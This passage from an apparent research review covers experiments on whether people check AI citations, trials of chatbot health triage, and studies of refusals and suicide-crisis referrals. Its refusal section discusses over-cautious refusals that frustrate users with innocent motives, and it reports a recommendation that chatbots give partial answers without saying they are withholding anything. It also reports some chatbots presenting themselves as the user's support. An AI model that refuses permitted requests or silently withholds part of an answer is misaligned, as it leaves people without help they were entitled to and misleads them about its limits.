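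Of the 197 participants who saw citations, 83 (42%) checked at least one. Hovering over a numeral counted as checking, even though it showed only the page's address. A person who hovered might notice that a link was off topic, but could not learn whether a relevant page supported the answer. The share who checked at least once was 25% among people with one citation per answer and 58% among those with five. People may be more curious when they see five numerals, or their pointer may cross one by accident more often.

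### Broken links that worked as well as good ones

A much larger experiment gives firmer evidence that people trust links regardless of quality. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 American adults Google's AI summaries for nine searches, such as "how often do adults need vaccines". Some people saw the summaries alone, and others saw the same summaries with reference links, which the researchers randomly made either valid or faulty (invented, broken or otherwise wrong).

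On average, links raised trust and people's willingness to share the answer with a friend, and whether the links were valid made no significant difference. Links significantly raised trust for only three of the nine searches: inflation policy, jobs replaced by AI, and civilian oversight of the police. They had no significant effect on trust for vaccines or healthcare.

People who saw links also clicked more and spent longer on the task than people who saw only the summary. So the links did not simply make people stop looking, though people who saw them also had more to click on. Li and Aral measured trust and intentions, and participants did not have to make any decision that a bad link could have made worse.

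### How often people open the links

The best data from everyday use are on Google searches. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, analysed a month of browsing by 900 American adults who had agreed to let software record the pages they visited. About 18% of their Google searches in March 2025 produced an AI Overview, a summary above the ordinary results. People clicked a source cited in the summary on about 1% of visits to results pages that had one.

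Users clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They also ended their browsing session more often when there was a summary (26% against 16%). Both differences remained after the researchers allowed for the kind of search and individual users' habits, but an observational study cannot show that the summaries caused them.

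The 1% figure is approximate. The researchers repeated the searches in April to see which links had appeared, and looked only at the first three in each summary, so they will have missed some clicks. On the other hand, Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* counted a click towards the summary when the page appeared in both the summary and the ordinary results.

A low click rate can overstate how often people fail to verify. Someone who wants a shop's closing time may have no reason to read further, and some clicks on ordinary results may have been checks on the summary. But even if all those clicks were checks, people checked through the results page on only about 9% of visits. That is far below the third of people who told the Reuters Institute they always or often clicked links in AI summaries, though its survey covered six countries and asked about habits.

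People click references more when asked to judge an answer. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) had 12 students use nine assistants and evaluate the accuracy of the answers, without mentioning the references. ChatGPT's references attracted the most attention, with a hover rate of about 22% and a click rate of about 12%. If hovering was also nearly twice as common as clicking in Ding's experiment, participants would have opened links for only about 5% of the answers.

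The table shows these rates beside those from an experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025). The paper also includes a smaller study in which people talked through their thinking as they worked.

| Study | Setting | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapekis and colleagues | Everyday Google searches | Visiting a cited page next | 1% |
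| Ding and colleagues | People's own questions, in a paid study | Hovering over a citation | 10% |
| Ouyang and Narechania | Students judging ChatGPT's answers | Clicking a reference | About 12% |
| Kim and colleagues | Online experiment with hard questions | Clicking at least one source | 26% |
| Kim and colleagues | Thinking aloud for a researcher | Clicking a source | 64% |

The studies differ in their questions, page designs and what they count, so the table can't show why their rates differ. Still, the rate of opening sources was lowest when nobody had set a task and highest when a researcher was listening. If a quarter of people open a source in an experiment, fewer would probably do so at home.

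### What links did to decisions

The 2025 experiment is especially useful because it recorded decisions as well as impressions. Kim, who led the experiment on "I'm not sure, but...", also led this one, with a partly different team. They gave 308 Americans eight questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Each question had two possible answers. A fictional assistant called Theta answered them and was right half the time. Its answer came alone, with an explanation, with three links, or with both.

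| | Answer alone | Links | Explanation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with Theta when it was right | 67% | 73% | 78% | 80% |
| Agreed with Theta when it was wrong | 78% | 68% | 83% | 77% |
| Confidence in own answer when Theta was wrong (1 to 7) | 4.92 | 5.43 | 5.47 | 5.61 |
| Rating of Theta's justification when it was wrong (1 to 7) | 2.81 | 3.90 | 5.51 | 5.44 |

(People agreed more with a bare wrong answer than with a bare right one because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong.)

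Explanations made people agree with Theta more often, whether it was right or wrong. Links lowered agreement with wrong answers by ten points and raised agreement with right ones by six. The six-point rise was not significant on its own, but the difference between the two changes was. Most designs in earlier sections reduced over-reliance only by making people warier of right answers too, but links seem to have avoided this.

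When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, people were less likely to follow it if it included links. But the links also led them to rate the answer's justification more highly and feel more confident in their own answers. Someone who saw only these ratings would have concluded that links make wrong answers more dangerous.

When the assistant was wrong, people did best with links alone and no explanation. But judging by the experiment's results, links alone would lead to more correct answers overall than links plus an explanation only if the assistant were right less than about 57% of the time. If it were right 90% of the time, people would answer 69% of questions correctly with links alone and 74% with both.

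Three of Theta's 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves. In one, Theta answered that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as 213 million out of about 430 million, which is roughly half. People agreed with the contradictory answers 70% of the time and with the consistent wrong ones 83% of the time. The contradictions were not planned, so differences between the questions may explain some of this gap.

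These results are close to a best case for citations. Kim and colleagues inspected the links, which came from the AI search engine Perplexity, and found that every page was real, relevant and generally accurate. They warn that junk or broken links presumably wouldn't help and might do harm by making a wrong answer look better supported, as one would expect from Li and Aral's trust ratings.

### Why people who check may be different

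Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked a source and 45 clicked all four times Theta gave links. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but did not open them. When Theta was right, the figures were 82% and 75%.

Those gaps may not reflect the benefit of opening a source, because the researchers randomly assigned the links, but participants chose whether to click them. People who click may be more careful, have more time, know more about the subject or already suspect the answer, and any of these could improve their accuracy without the page. The gaps could also understate the benefit. If people click mainly when they are confused, they may do no better than others even though the page helped them.

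When the AI's answer was wrong, people answered correctly 27% of the time if it had links and 19.5% if it didn't, a gain of about eight points. This comparison doesn't depend on who chose to click. People clicked in only a quarter of the cases with links. If the whole gain came from those cases, clicking must have raised accuracy in them by about 32 points, and the same people would have been right only about 5% of the time without clicking. That seems too low, since people who ignored the links were right 24% of the time. Chance may have inflated the gain, or the links may have helped some people who never opened them, perhaps by making them reconsider.

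When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source still ended up with the wrong answer 63% of the time, even though the pages were mostly accurate. People were no more likely to open a source when Theta was wrong than when it was right.

An experiment that tracked people's browsing beyond the assistant's own links found a similar pattern. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot that searched the web, cited its sources and was wrong half the time at first. A button on each page opened a Google search, and people could use any other site or AI tool. With participants' consent, a browser extension recorded the web addresses they visited.

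Checking was mostly a habit. Of 199 people, 82 visited ordinary web pages on all six questions, 63 on none, and 54 on some. Whether the chatbot was right made no detectable difference to whether people looked elsewhere, but those who generally trusted chatbots more were much less likely to visit a web page.

People still relied on the chatbot even though they had a search button. After adjusting for other factors, their odds of answering correctly were about eight times as high when the chatbot's first answer was right as when it was wrong. The number of ordinary web pages they visited did not predict their accuracy.

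That last result is weaker evidence about web search than it seems, because the researchers chose questions on which sources conflict. For the chatbot's wrong answer, they used the most common misleading answer in the search results. For example, the chatbot sometimes said that Asian elephants were the first non-primates to recognise themselves in a mirror. The researchers' answer was bottlenose dolphins, in a 2001 study, but the 2006 elephant study became more famous and several websites call it the first. A careful user could search, find elephants again and feel reassured. Searching should help more on questions where most pages are right.

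Yazan and colleagues found that people who consulted other AI tools more often were more accurate, but that each person was no more accurate on questions for which they visited more AI pages than their own average. The advantage therefore seems to come from the kind of person who consults several tools. The researchers suggest consulting other AI tools as a way to verify answers, but people who adopt the habit might not become more accurate.

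Low click rates on citations can understate how much people check. In the experiment, counting those clicks would have missed nearly all the checking, because people who checked usually ran their own search. The chatbot's links made up only 1% of the ordinary web pages people visited. However, the share who checked was probably higher than it would be in ordinary use, because many people abandoned the study when they learned about the browser extension, and those who stayed saw a search button beside every question.

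### A button that does the checking

Half of Yazan's participants got a version of the chatbot with emojis and a friendly tone. They agreed with its wrong answers more often than the other half did, though they were no less likely to check them. *Chat but Verify*, an experiment with 477 adults at Penn State, tested a conversational style alongside a verification tool.

Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, told participants that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each person submitted one question from a list and received false information, such as the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. People found the false claims more credible when the assistant was more conversational.

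The researchers also randomly varied how people could verify the claims. Some had no way to check, some saw only an icon warning that the information might be incorrect, some had to click a button that checked the claim before they could continue, and some could choose whether to click it. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, reports for the university that nearly half of those with the optional button used it. Trust fell only among people who clicked. The warning icon alone was not enough, much like ChatGPT's standing disclaimer in the trials described earlier.

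People who chose to click may have had lower trust partly because they already had doubts. When the button was compulsory, both sceptical and trusting people had to click it, so comparing them with the group that had no button would isolate the effect of checking.

Nearly half is much higher than the 1% in Google searches, but the task was very different. People saw one answer, on a health question, in what they thought was a product test, and they could find out with one click whether evidence backed the claim. With a citation, readers have to check that themselves. A company could offer such a button only if it had a checker more reliable than the assistant. Since every claim in the experiment was false, we also can't tell from the results whether people would use the button to regain confidence in a true one.

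### Does the cited page support the claim?

A reader who opens a citation can catch an error only if the page contains the right information. Kim and colleagues cite a human evaluation by Liu, Zhang and Liang, which found that popular AI search engines often gave inaccurate citations and made statements that their sources did not support. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) measures whether sources support an answer by splitting it into single claims and comparing each with its cited page.

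Counting citations is easier than checking them, but it is a poor way to judge accuracy. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), GPT-5 had a citation rate of 97.8% and answered 85.0% of questions about the news correctly. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest citation rate of the six models, 84.7%, but answered 93.7% correctly. Citation rate and accuracy were not significantly correlated across the six models (p = 0.54), though with so few models the test could have detected only a very strong correlation.

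Ouyang and Narechania scored 1,517 references, collected in July 2025, on qualities including accuracy, and gave made-up or inaccessible references the lowest mark. On a scale from 1 to 4, ChatGPT's references averaged 3.25 for accuracy and those of the Chinese model Qwen averaged 2.27. These scores don't measure whether a page supports the claim it is cited for. A government page on vaccines may be entirely accurate but not mention the dose for which an assistant cites it. The evidence that citations can fail to support claims is therefore stronger than the evidence on how often this happens with current assistants.

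Even if every citation were perfect, checking them all would take more time than most people are likely to spend. *Sources of Truth* (2026) audited answers about mental health and found that the typical English answer from ChatGPT, Perplexity or Google's AI Overviews had 10 to 12 citations. Answers about medication averaged 44, though a minority of very long lists from ChatGPT raised that average. Kim's participants spent about a minute longer on a question when they opened a source. At that pace, checking ten citations would take about ten minutes. If one of the ten were bad, someone who opened one at random would have a one-in-ten chance of finding it.

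A reader who opened every link would still see only the pages the assistant cited. In the larger of two samples in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, ChatGPT cited about 13% of the results its searches returned. If an uncited page contradicted the answer, the reader could not tell from the citations.

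## Health advice and the decision to see a doctor

In most of the experiments so far, the researchers chose the questions and participants only had to judge the answers. Someone who feels ill has to decide what to tell the assistant, which affects the answer, and then whether to stay at home, book an appointment or call an ambulance. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) surveyed 3,488 American adults in June 2026 for *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*. A quarter said they use chatbots to work out what is causing symptoms, and 15% said they use them to help decide whether to go to a doctor.

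The main evidence on how well this works is a randomised trial with 1,298 UK adults, which Bean, Rocher and colleagues (2026) describe in *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* as the largest of its kind. Doctors wrote ten scenarios with symptoms, medical history and details of daily life. The scenarios ranged from a common cold to a life-threatening bleed on the brain, and one described a new mother who was constantly exhausted and out of breath. Participants had to say which conditions might explain the symptoms and choose what the person should do, from treating themselves to calling an ambulance.

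The researchers randomly divided participants into four groups. Three groups each used a different language model: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+. The fourth, the control group, used whatever they would normally use at home. Most typed the symptoms into a search engine, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. The results below come from heise's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*.

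| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | 34.5% at most | About 43% |
| People using their usual resources | 47% | About 43% |

People who used a chatbot did worse than the control group at naming a condition, but neither group did better at choosing a level of care. Recognising an illness and judging its urgency therefore seem to be partly separate skills.

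The models also often misjudged urgency. If every participant had copied the level of care that a model recommended after reading the full scenario, about 56 in 100 would have chosen correctly instead of 43. Telling people to trust the assistant more would therefore not solve the problem, because about 44 in 100 would still choose wrongly.

These percentages also count every mistake equally, even though staying in bed with a brain haemorrhage can be fatal and seeing a doctor about a cold only wastes time. According to a commentary in BMJ Future Health (2026), the chatbots tended to underestimate how serious a condition might be, which is the more dangerous error.

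Ute Schmid of the University of Bamberg told heise that it is somewhat misleading to say the models did better "alone", because people with experience of language models had probably written the queries. Her objection is reasonable, because a doctor who writes a complete summary has already helped the model a good deal by deciding which details matter. The gap between 94.9% and 34.5% is better understood as the difference between a case that a doctor has written up and one that a member of the public describes in their own words.

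### Where the right answer was lost

According to heise, the models named at least one relevant condition in 65% to 73% of the conversations. A model given the full scenario could identify a relevant condition in about 95 of every 100 cases, but fewer than 35 of every 100 participants gave one in their final answer. So for every 100 cases, roughly 22 to 30 correct answers were lost before the model named the condition, and another 30 to 39 were lost afterwards. At best, about half the people who received a correct suggestion used it. The true share may be lower, because some participants may have recognised the condition without the model's help.

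Part of the first loss came from details that users left out. Sensible Medicine's *I invented a headache to test AI* reports that the researchers read 30 conversations closely and found the first message incomplete in 16 of them. Because the sample is so small, the share across all conversations could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 70%. *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star, describes a participant whose scenario was about gallstones. The participant mentioned severe stomach pains lasting an hour but didn't say exactly where the pain was or how often it came, and the model suggested indigestion.

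An incomplete first message needn't lead to a wrong answer. Patients rarely tell a doctor everything at once either, so the doctor asks questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients. For 66 of them, the referral letter and the patient's account were enough to reach the eventual diagnosis. Bean told The New York Times that chatbots should ask follow-up questions as doctors do, and that users should not necessarily have to write the perfect question.

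The participants left out some relevant details even though they had all of them in writing. People with real symptoms have no such summary. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025), an analysis of real health conversations with chatbots, suggests that people seeking health advice also omit context unintentionally, and that the replies can mislead them as a result.

Users then had to choose among the suggestions. Bean and colleagues report that replies often mixed good recommendations with poor ones, and that users struggled to tell them apart. A list of possible conditions may include the right one, but a reader without medical training has little basis for picking it out. Advice on what to do can pose the same problem. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of chatbots' advice on when to seek care, warns against long replies that combine home treatment, emergency warnings and follow-up questions, because a lay reader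 can't easily see which to act on first.

A GP who helped run the trial writes in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* that participants did not always notice or remember the relevant diagnosis when giving their final answer. The scoring does not distinguish this from under-reliance, where a person rejects a correct suggestion. A warning that the chatbot can make mistakes would not help someone who missed or forgot the suggestion, and it might lead others to discard a correct one they had noticed. A short summary at the end of the conversation would probably be more useful, though the trial didn't test one.

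### Two descriptions of one headache

Two participants were given the same scenario, a subarachnoid haemorrhage (a type of stroke with bleeding around the brain). Both described it to GPT-4o, and The Star prints their messages and the replies.

| | First participant | Second participant |
|---|---|---|
| Headache | "Terrible" | "The worst headache ever" |
| How it began | Not mentioned | Suddenly |
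| Neck | Stiff, unable to look down | Stiff |
| Light | Hurts the eyes | Unbearable |
| Question asked | None | What action to take |
| Likely cause, according to GPT-4o | Migraine or tension headache | Possibly meningitis or a brain haemorrhage |
| Advice | Rest in a dark room, drink fluids, consider painkillers | Go to the emergency room or call emergency services |

Bean described the lesson as "Very, very small words make very big differences". The differences in wording were small, but one was medically important. In *Medical chatbots* (2026), the biostatistician Thomas Lumley points out that a sudden start is a sign of a very serious event. He also counts the stiff neck as such a sign, and both participants had mentioned it. The first conversation therefore gave some reason for concern, and GPT-4o could have asked whether the headache had come on suddenly, but it suggested a harmless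 cause instead.

It's impossible to tell from this pair which difference changed the advice, because the second participant also described the pain more strongly and asked directly what to do. Chatbots can give different replies to identical messages, so a proper test would change one phrase at a time and repeat each version many times.

The first participant had little chance of spotting the problem. The reply was calm and plausible, and it ended by recommending seeing a healthcare professional if the symptoms persisted or got worse. In the study by Reis and colleagues, nearly every answer to a patient's question contained a referral of this kind. This one was far too weak, because someone with a bleed around the brain should not wait to see whether it gets worse. ChatGPT's standing disclaimer to check important information would not have helped either, because this participant needed to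 know that one missing detail could mean the headache was an emergency.

### What newer tests add

The trial provides more evidence about the difficulty disclaimers would have to overcome than about disclaimers themselves. The review by Blanchard and colleagues lists it as testing no cues and as examining reliance but not scepticism or verification. It therefore can't show whether people who followed bad advice had doubted it.

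The symptoms were also imaginary. Ethan Goh, who leads a Stanford network that evaluates medical AI, told The New York Times that people might use a chatbot differently for their own health. Real symptoms could make them better or worse at using it. A person in pain can notice things that no written scenario contains and has more reason to keep asking, but may also be frightened or hoping to hear that nothing is wrong.

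The models in the trial are also old. They were among the best available in late 2024, but OpenAI told The New York Times that it has since retired the version tested. The company says its current models are much better at health questions and about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question. Without the starting rate, it is hard to judge the size of that change, since a sixfold increase could take the rate from 2% to 12% or from 15% to 90%. More follow-up questions should help when users leave out details, but they would help less when users receive the right suggestion and don't use it.

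Most of the newer evidence comes from tests of models without real users. A team including Girish Nadkarni of Mount Sinai tested ChatGPT Health, a version of the chatbot for health questions, on 60 written cases. The researchers supplied complete information, unlike many of Bean's participants. *CARE-Bench* reports that, in the team's test, the chatbot underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of clear emergencies and overestimated the urgency of 64.8% of cases that people could have managed at home. Riddle (2026) reports in *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* that in one emergency the chatbot failed to send a patient with a dangerous complication of diabetes to hospital. Nadkarni told Riddle that the chatbot recognised textbook emergencies but had trouble with more complicated cases where timing mattered.

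If the chatbot had always understated urgency, users could have corrected for this by seeking care one step sooner than it advised. Because it sometimes overstated urgency, that rule would also have sent more people with minor complaints to a doctor.

Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) argue in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure* that the test was unlike ordinary use because it made the chatbot choose one of four lettered options and discouraged it from asking questions. They tried 17 scenarios on five newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, and blamed the format for the failures. Their criticism is a good reason not to read 51.6% as the rate at which ChatGPT Health misjudges emergencies at home. But it doesn't apply to Bean's trial, where participants could write whatever they liked and continue the conversation for as long as they wanted.

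Chatbots do much better with simulated patients, played by another AI, than with real people, according to the commentary in BMJ Future Health. So even a current model's good score in such a test may not carry over to real people. The Oxford team plans to repeat its study in other countries and languages and to follow changes over time, according to Reuters' *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods for patients* (2026). Until someone repeats the study with current models, the size of the gap today is uncertain. Better medical knowledge alone is unlikely to have closed it, because the old models already recognised 94.9% of the conditions when given the full scenario.

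### Seeking care or skipping it

Outside the trial, most people who ask a chatbot about their health also see doctors. Raynes and Maese surveyed more than 5,500 American adults in late 2025 for *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*. Of those who had used AI for health information in the previous 30 days, 59% said they used it for research before a visit and 56% after one.

Some did stay away, however. In the same survey, 14% of recent users said that AI advice had led them to skip a visit in the past month. The question, which West Health-Gallup's *Avoided healthcare visit due to AI-generated healthcare information (last 30 days)* reproduces, asked specifically about a provider the person would otherwise have seen. That is better than asking whether people used AI and then saw no doctor, since many would never have gone. But it still relies on people knowing what they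 would have done. (Raynes and Maese project the result to 14 million adults. That is hard to square with their finding that a quarter of adults have used AI for health information, because 14% of a quarter would be about 9 million.)

British survey results were similar. King's Health Partners (2026) found that 15% of the public had used a chatbot for health advice instead of contacting a GP or another NHS service. About a fifth of these people said they had decided against a consultation because of something a chatbot told them (Patient Safety Learning). Research Live's *Seventh of the public using AI for health advice* gives a sample of 2,093 adults, so this group was roughly 65 people, or 3% of everyone surveyed. The British figure of about a fifth is higher than the American 14%, but the British question had no 30-day limit and went to people who had already used AI in place of the health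 service.

Skipping a visit can be the right decision. If a chatbot correctly tells someone that a cold will pass, the patient saves time and the doctor can see somebody else. Neither survey recorded what was wrong with the people who stayed at home, so we can't tell which decisions were sensible and which were dangerous. Yet the reasons people give are worrying in light of the trial. In the British survey, 39% of chatbot users said they were unsure whether their problem was serious enough for a GP, according to IET's *One in seven turning to AI chatbots for health advice*. Participants in Bean's trial got that kind of judgement right only about 43% of the time.

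Others ask a chatbot because seeing a doctor takes time or money, or because they can't easily get an appointment. The Star's *Why many Americans are turning to AI for health advice* (2026) describes Rakesia Wilson, an assistant principal in Alabama who sometimes works 70 hours a week and asks ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot whether an ailment is worth time off for an appointment. In a poll by the health research organisation KFF (2026), 19% of people who had used AI for health advice gave the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason, and 18% said they had no regular provider or couldn't get an appointment.

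These obstacles make it difficult to say how much care AI advice prevents. KFF found that 58% of people who had asked AI about their physical health followed up with a doctor, compared with 42% of those who had asked about their mental health. Those who didn't follow up include people who got better, people who couldn't afford to go and people whom a chatbot had reassured. Those who did may already have had an appointment, so their visits were not necessarily a check on the chatbot.

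A smaller survey, *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models* (Yun and Bickmore, 2025), found that 19.4% of 63 chatbot users had cross-checked the health information they received and 48.4% had followed the advice. Both rates were lower than for search engines and health websites. Verification may be low partly because many users weren't planning to act on the answer.

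People's general trust in AI health information is a poor guide to what they do. Only 4% of the recent users in Raynes and Maese's survey strongly trusted the information and about a third distrusted it, but 14% had skipped a visit because of what the AI told them. Many regular users are more confident in their own ability to judge the information. In a separate poll in May, KFF (2026) found that 69% of those who used AI for health information at least monthly felt able to tell whether it was true. Bean's trial suggests that this confidence is often misplaced, though the trial had different participants and didn't ask them the same question.

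Doctors disagree about what patients should do in the meantime. Robert Wachter of the University of California, San Francisco, told Riddle that AI advice is much better than nothing when care is hard to get. The trial doesn't refute that, because its control group could use search engines and the NHS website, but it does suggest that people with internet access have other options at least as good. Adam Rodman of Harvard Medical School recommends using a chatbot before or after an appointment and advises against relying on it to assess an emergency. Under his advice, patients can still use a chatbot for explanations while a clinician judges urgency, but this doesn't help someone who is still deciding whether to make an appointment.

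Tools built to help people decide whether to see a doctor may do better than general chatbots. Cheng (2026), writing for the medical news site 2 Minute Medicine, summarises a study by Cotte and colleagues of what patients intended to do after using an AI symptom checker and what care they received. Patients became less uncertain and used health services more appropriately. The result may not apply to general chatbots. Marecka, Nowicka and colleagues (2026) explain in *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* that symptom checkers have traditionally used a structured questionnaire. With a questionnaire, a patient doesn't have to know that the sudden start of a headache is worth mentioning.

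## Refusals, crisis referrals and parental controls

AI assistants refuse some requests, and they usually urge users who mention suicide to contact a crisis line. ChatGPT can also alert a parent or friend if someone has set this up in advance.

### How people judge a refusal

In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), Zheng, Hu and colleagues asked 480 Americans to rate a chatbot's replies to requests that could be innocent or harmful. Each request came with a motive for the participant to imagine. Someone asking for classic jokes, for example, was either compiling a light-hearted coffee-table book or looking for material to offend a particular group.

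Each participant rated eight replies on scales from 1 to 7. Four were full answers. The other four were a flat refusal, a refusal with a reason, a refusal with an offer of something related, and a partial answer that contained only general information, with no mention that the chatbot was withholding anything. The averages below are derived from the paper's regression.

| | Helpful | Satisfying | Transparent | Frustrating | Would use again |
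|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.38 | 5.52 | 5.35 | 2.30 | 5.49 |
| Partial answer | 3.96 | 4.11 | 4.41 | 3.41 | 4.28 |
| Refusal with a reason | 2.30 | 2.84 | 4.25 | 4.61 | 3.30 |
| Refusal with an alternative | 2.59 | 2.78 | 3.58 | 4.57 | 3.24 |
| Flat refusal | 1.70 | 2.07 | 2.72 | 5.15 | 2.51 |

Giving a reason made a refusal seem much more transparent, but only slightly more helpful. Zheng and colleagues recommend partial answers, which did less than half as much damage as flat refusals on every measure. That is sensible advice for a company that wants satisfied users, but poor advice for one that wants users to understand the assistant's limits, because a partial answer, unlike a refusal, doesn't tell them that the chatbot has declined. People still rated partial answers about as transparent as refusals with a reason.

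Participants did notice that partial answers left something out. When asked how far the chatbot had complied with the request, they scored partial answers 1.34 points below full ones. But they may have thought the partial answers were just vague. Someone trying to recover deleted family messages could read a few generalities and conclude that recovery is impossible, when a repair shop might be able to do it.

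The survey had no question about why participants thought the chatbot had refused, so it can't show whether they could tell a safety rule from a lack of knowledge or a technical fault. It also ended with the ratings and did not record whether people would have rephrased the question, given up or gone elsewhere. The low score for using the chatbot again after a flat refusal suggests that some would have left, but participants were only stating what they would do after an imaginary request.

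People playing someone with an innocent motive seem to have been less satisfied with refusals than people playing someone with a harmful one. The paper's coefficients imply a gap of about 0.6 points for both flat and explained refusals. The paper's text reports the opposite, but it relies on interaction terms. Each group saw refusals for only one kind of motive, so the design cannot separate those terms from the difference between the groups. If people with innocent motives are indeed less satisfied, they are also the ones an over-cautious rule mostly hurts.

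In mental health conversations, a refusal often comes with a referral. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) draws on a survey of 53 people and on 16 interviews with users and mental health professionals. It treats a refusal as a sequence of four stages: what the user expected, the wording, the referral, and what happens afterwards. Zheng's ratings cover only the wording.

### What chatbots do when a user mentions suicide

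OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the triggers for crisis messages in general terms. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refuse requests for instructions on suicide or self-harm and to show local crisis resources instead. ChatGPT may also suggest a helpline, a professional or a trusted person in other "sensitive moments". American users may see a message headed "Help is available", with details of 988, the national Suicide and Crisis Lifeline.

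Chatbots almost always refer users who openly mention suicide to outside help. For *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots in September 2026, each beginning with a simulated user disclosing suicidal thoughts. The first reply recommended outside help in 99.7% of the conversations, and nearly all of these referrals named a specific resource such as a crisis line.

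The simulated user then declined, for instance by saying they would rather keep talking to the chatbot. If the next reply still recommended outside help, the user declined again, up to ten times. The table compares ChatGPT's default model with the most and least persistent of the 17 models. The last three columns give shares of the replies that came after the user declined help.

| | Still recommending help after ten refusals | Urged outside help | Asked about the user's safety | Acknowledged its own limits |
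|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99% | 100% | 2% | 90% |
| ChatGPT default model | 0% | 43% | 98% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 3% | 100% | 1% |

Gemini repeated the referral but hardly ever asked whether the user was safe. Claude asked every time but stopped giving the referral almost immediately. After the user changed the subject, Claude returned to the referral in 76% of conversations, compared with 34% for ChatGPT's default model.

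Across the 17 chatbots, those that stopped referring users to outside help after fewer refusals from the user were more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support. Nepal and colleagues also compared five pairs of consecutive versions, and the newer version stopped sooner in every pair. In OpenAI's two pairs, the number of refusals needed to end the referrals fell by about half.

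More persistence is not necessarily better, and Nepal and colleagues say the right amount is unknown. Repeating a phone number does little for someone who has a reason not to call it, yet only 2% of the replies urging outside help asked what was stopping the user from seeking it. The researchers tested the models through the developer interface, so the ChatGPT app may behave differently. Because the audit involved no real users, it can show only what chatbots offer.

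### From a helpline number to a person who helps

A referral to a crisis line helps only if the user calls or texts, someone answers, and the conversation does some good. The last step has reasonable support. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that 988 reduces immediate risk for people who contact it, but the paper's own survey suggests that few people reach that step.

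In one study, 53 American adults described a time when they had turned to AI in a mental health crisis. None reported contacting a helpline afterwards, even when the chatbot had kept recommending one. One participant was frustrated because "it mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline", and eventually went to sleep.

Zero out of 53 is striking, but the paper does not report how many participants had received a referral. Only four described active suicidal thoughts as the reason they turned to AI. The result would be compatible with a true contact rate of about 5% if all 53 had seen a helpline number, and the rate could be as high as 18% if only 15 had. The participants had volunteered through the website and newsletter of the charity Mental Health America, and most were satisfied with their AI conversation, so they may have felt less need to call anyone.

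Many of them did reach another person. After the conversation, 20% sought professional care and 18% talked to a friend, relative or other peer. One called their regular therapist in the morning. A count of helpline calls would have missed these contacts. But the survey had no comparison group, so it can't show that the chatbot prompted them, and some people might have reached out sooner without the chatbot.

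Older evidence from search engines also points to low uptake. In *Suicide Prevention Using Google Ads*, Onie, Berlinquette and colleagues (2023) placed advertisements beside crisis-related searches for 16 days, linking to a page that helped people find the national suicide hotline's number. A second campaign ran for 19 days and linked to a website with more varied material, including stories from people with lived experience. Nepal and colleagues cite this trial for the finding that only a minority of people who see crisis-line information during a search go on to call.

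On the social network Tumblr, Dobias and colleagues tested a brief exercise as an alternative to a phone number. People could complete it on their own, which is much less demanding than calling a stranger. Ajmani and colleagues report that people who searched for terms such as self-harm saw the exercise, and that it reduced self-hatred.

Reluctance to involve other people is a large part of the difficulty. In the survey by Ajmani and colleagues, 33% of participants had chosen AI because they feared other people's judgement, and 26% because they did not want to burden anyone. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), a larger survey of people who use AI for emotional support, reports that 56.9% frequently used it to get through intense distress. Those who had thought about suicide in the past year relied on AI more and reported more harmful experiences with it, though they described similar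 benefits on average. The paper acknowledges that the survey cannot establish that fear of being a burden caused the extra reliance. Still, advising someone with that fear to call a helpline means recommending what they were trying to avoid.

Even a low contact rate could matter at ChatGPT's scale. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its roughly 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If one in a hundred of them contacted a helpline because of a referral, that would be 12,000 people a week. Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*, estimate that ChatGPT's suicide-related conversations are several times the volume of the 988 line. So if most of these users called, the line would need far more staff.

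### Alerts to parents

With an alert, the person in distress doesn't have to make the call. OpenAI published *Introducing parental controls* in September 2025 and has since added new kinds of alert. To link accounts, a parent uses ChatGPT's settings to send an invitation to the teenager's phone number or email address, and the teenager must accept it. A teenager can also invite a parent.

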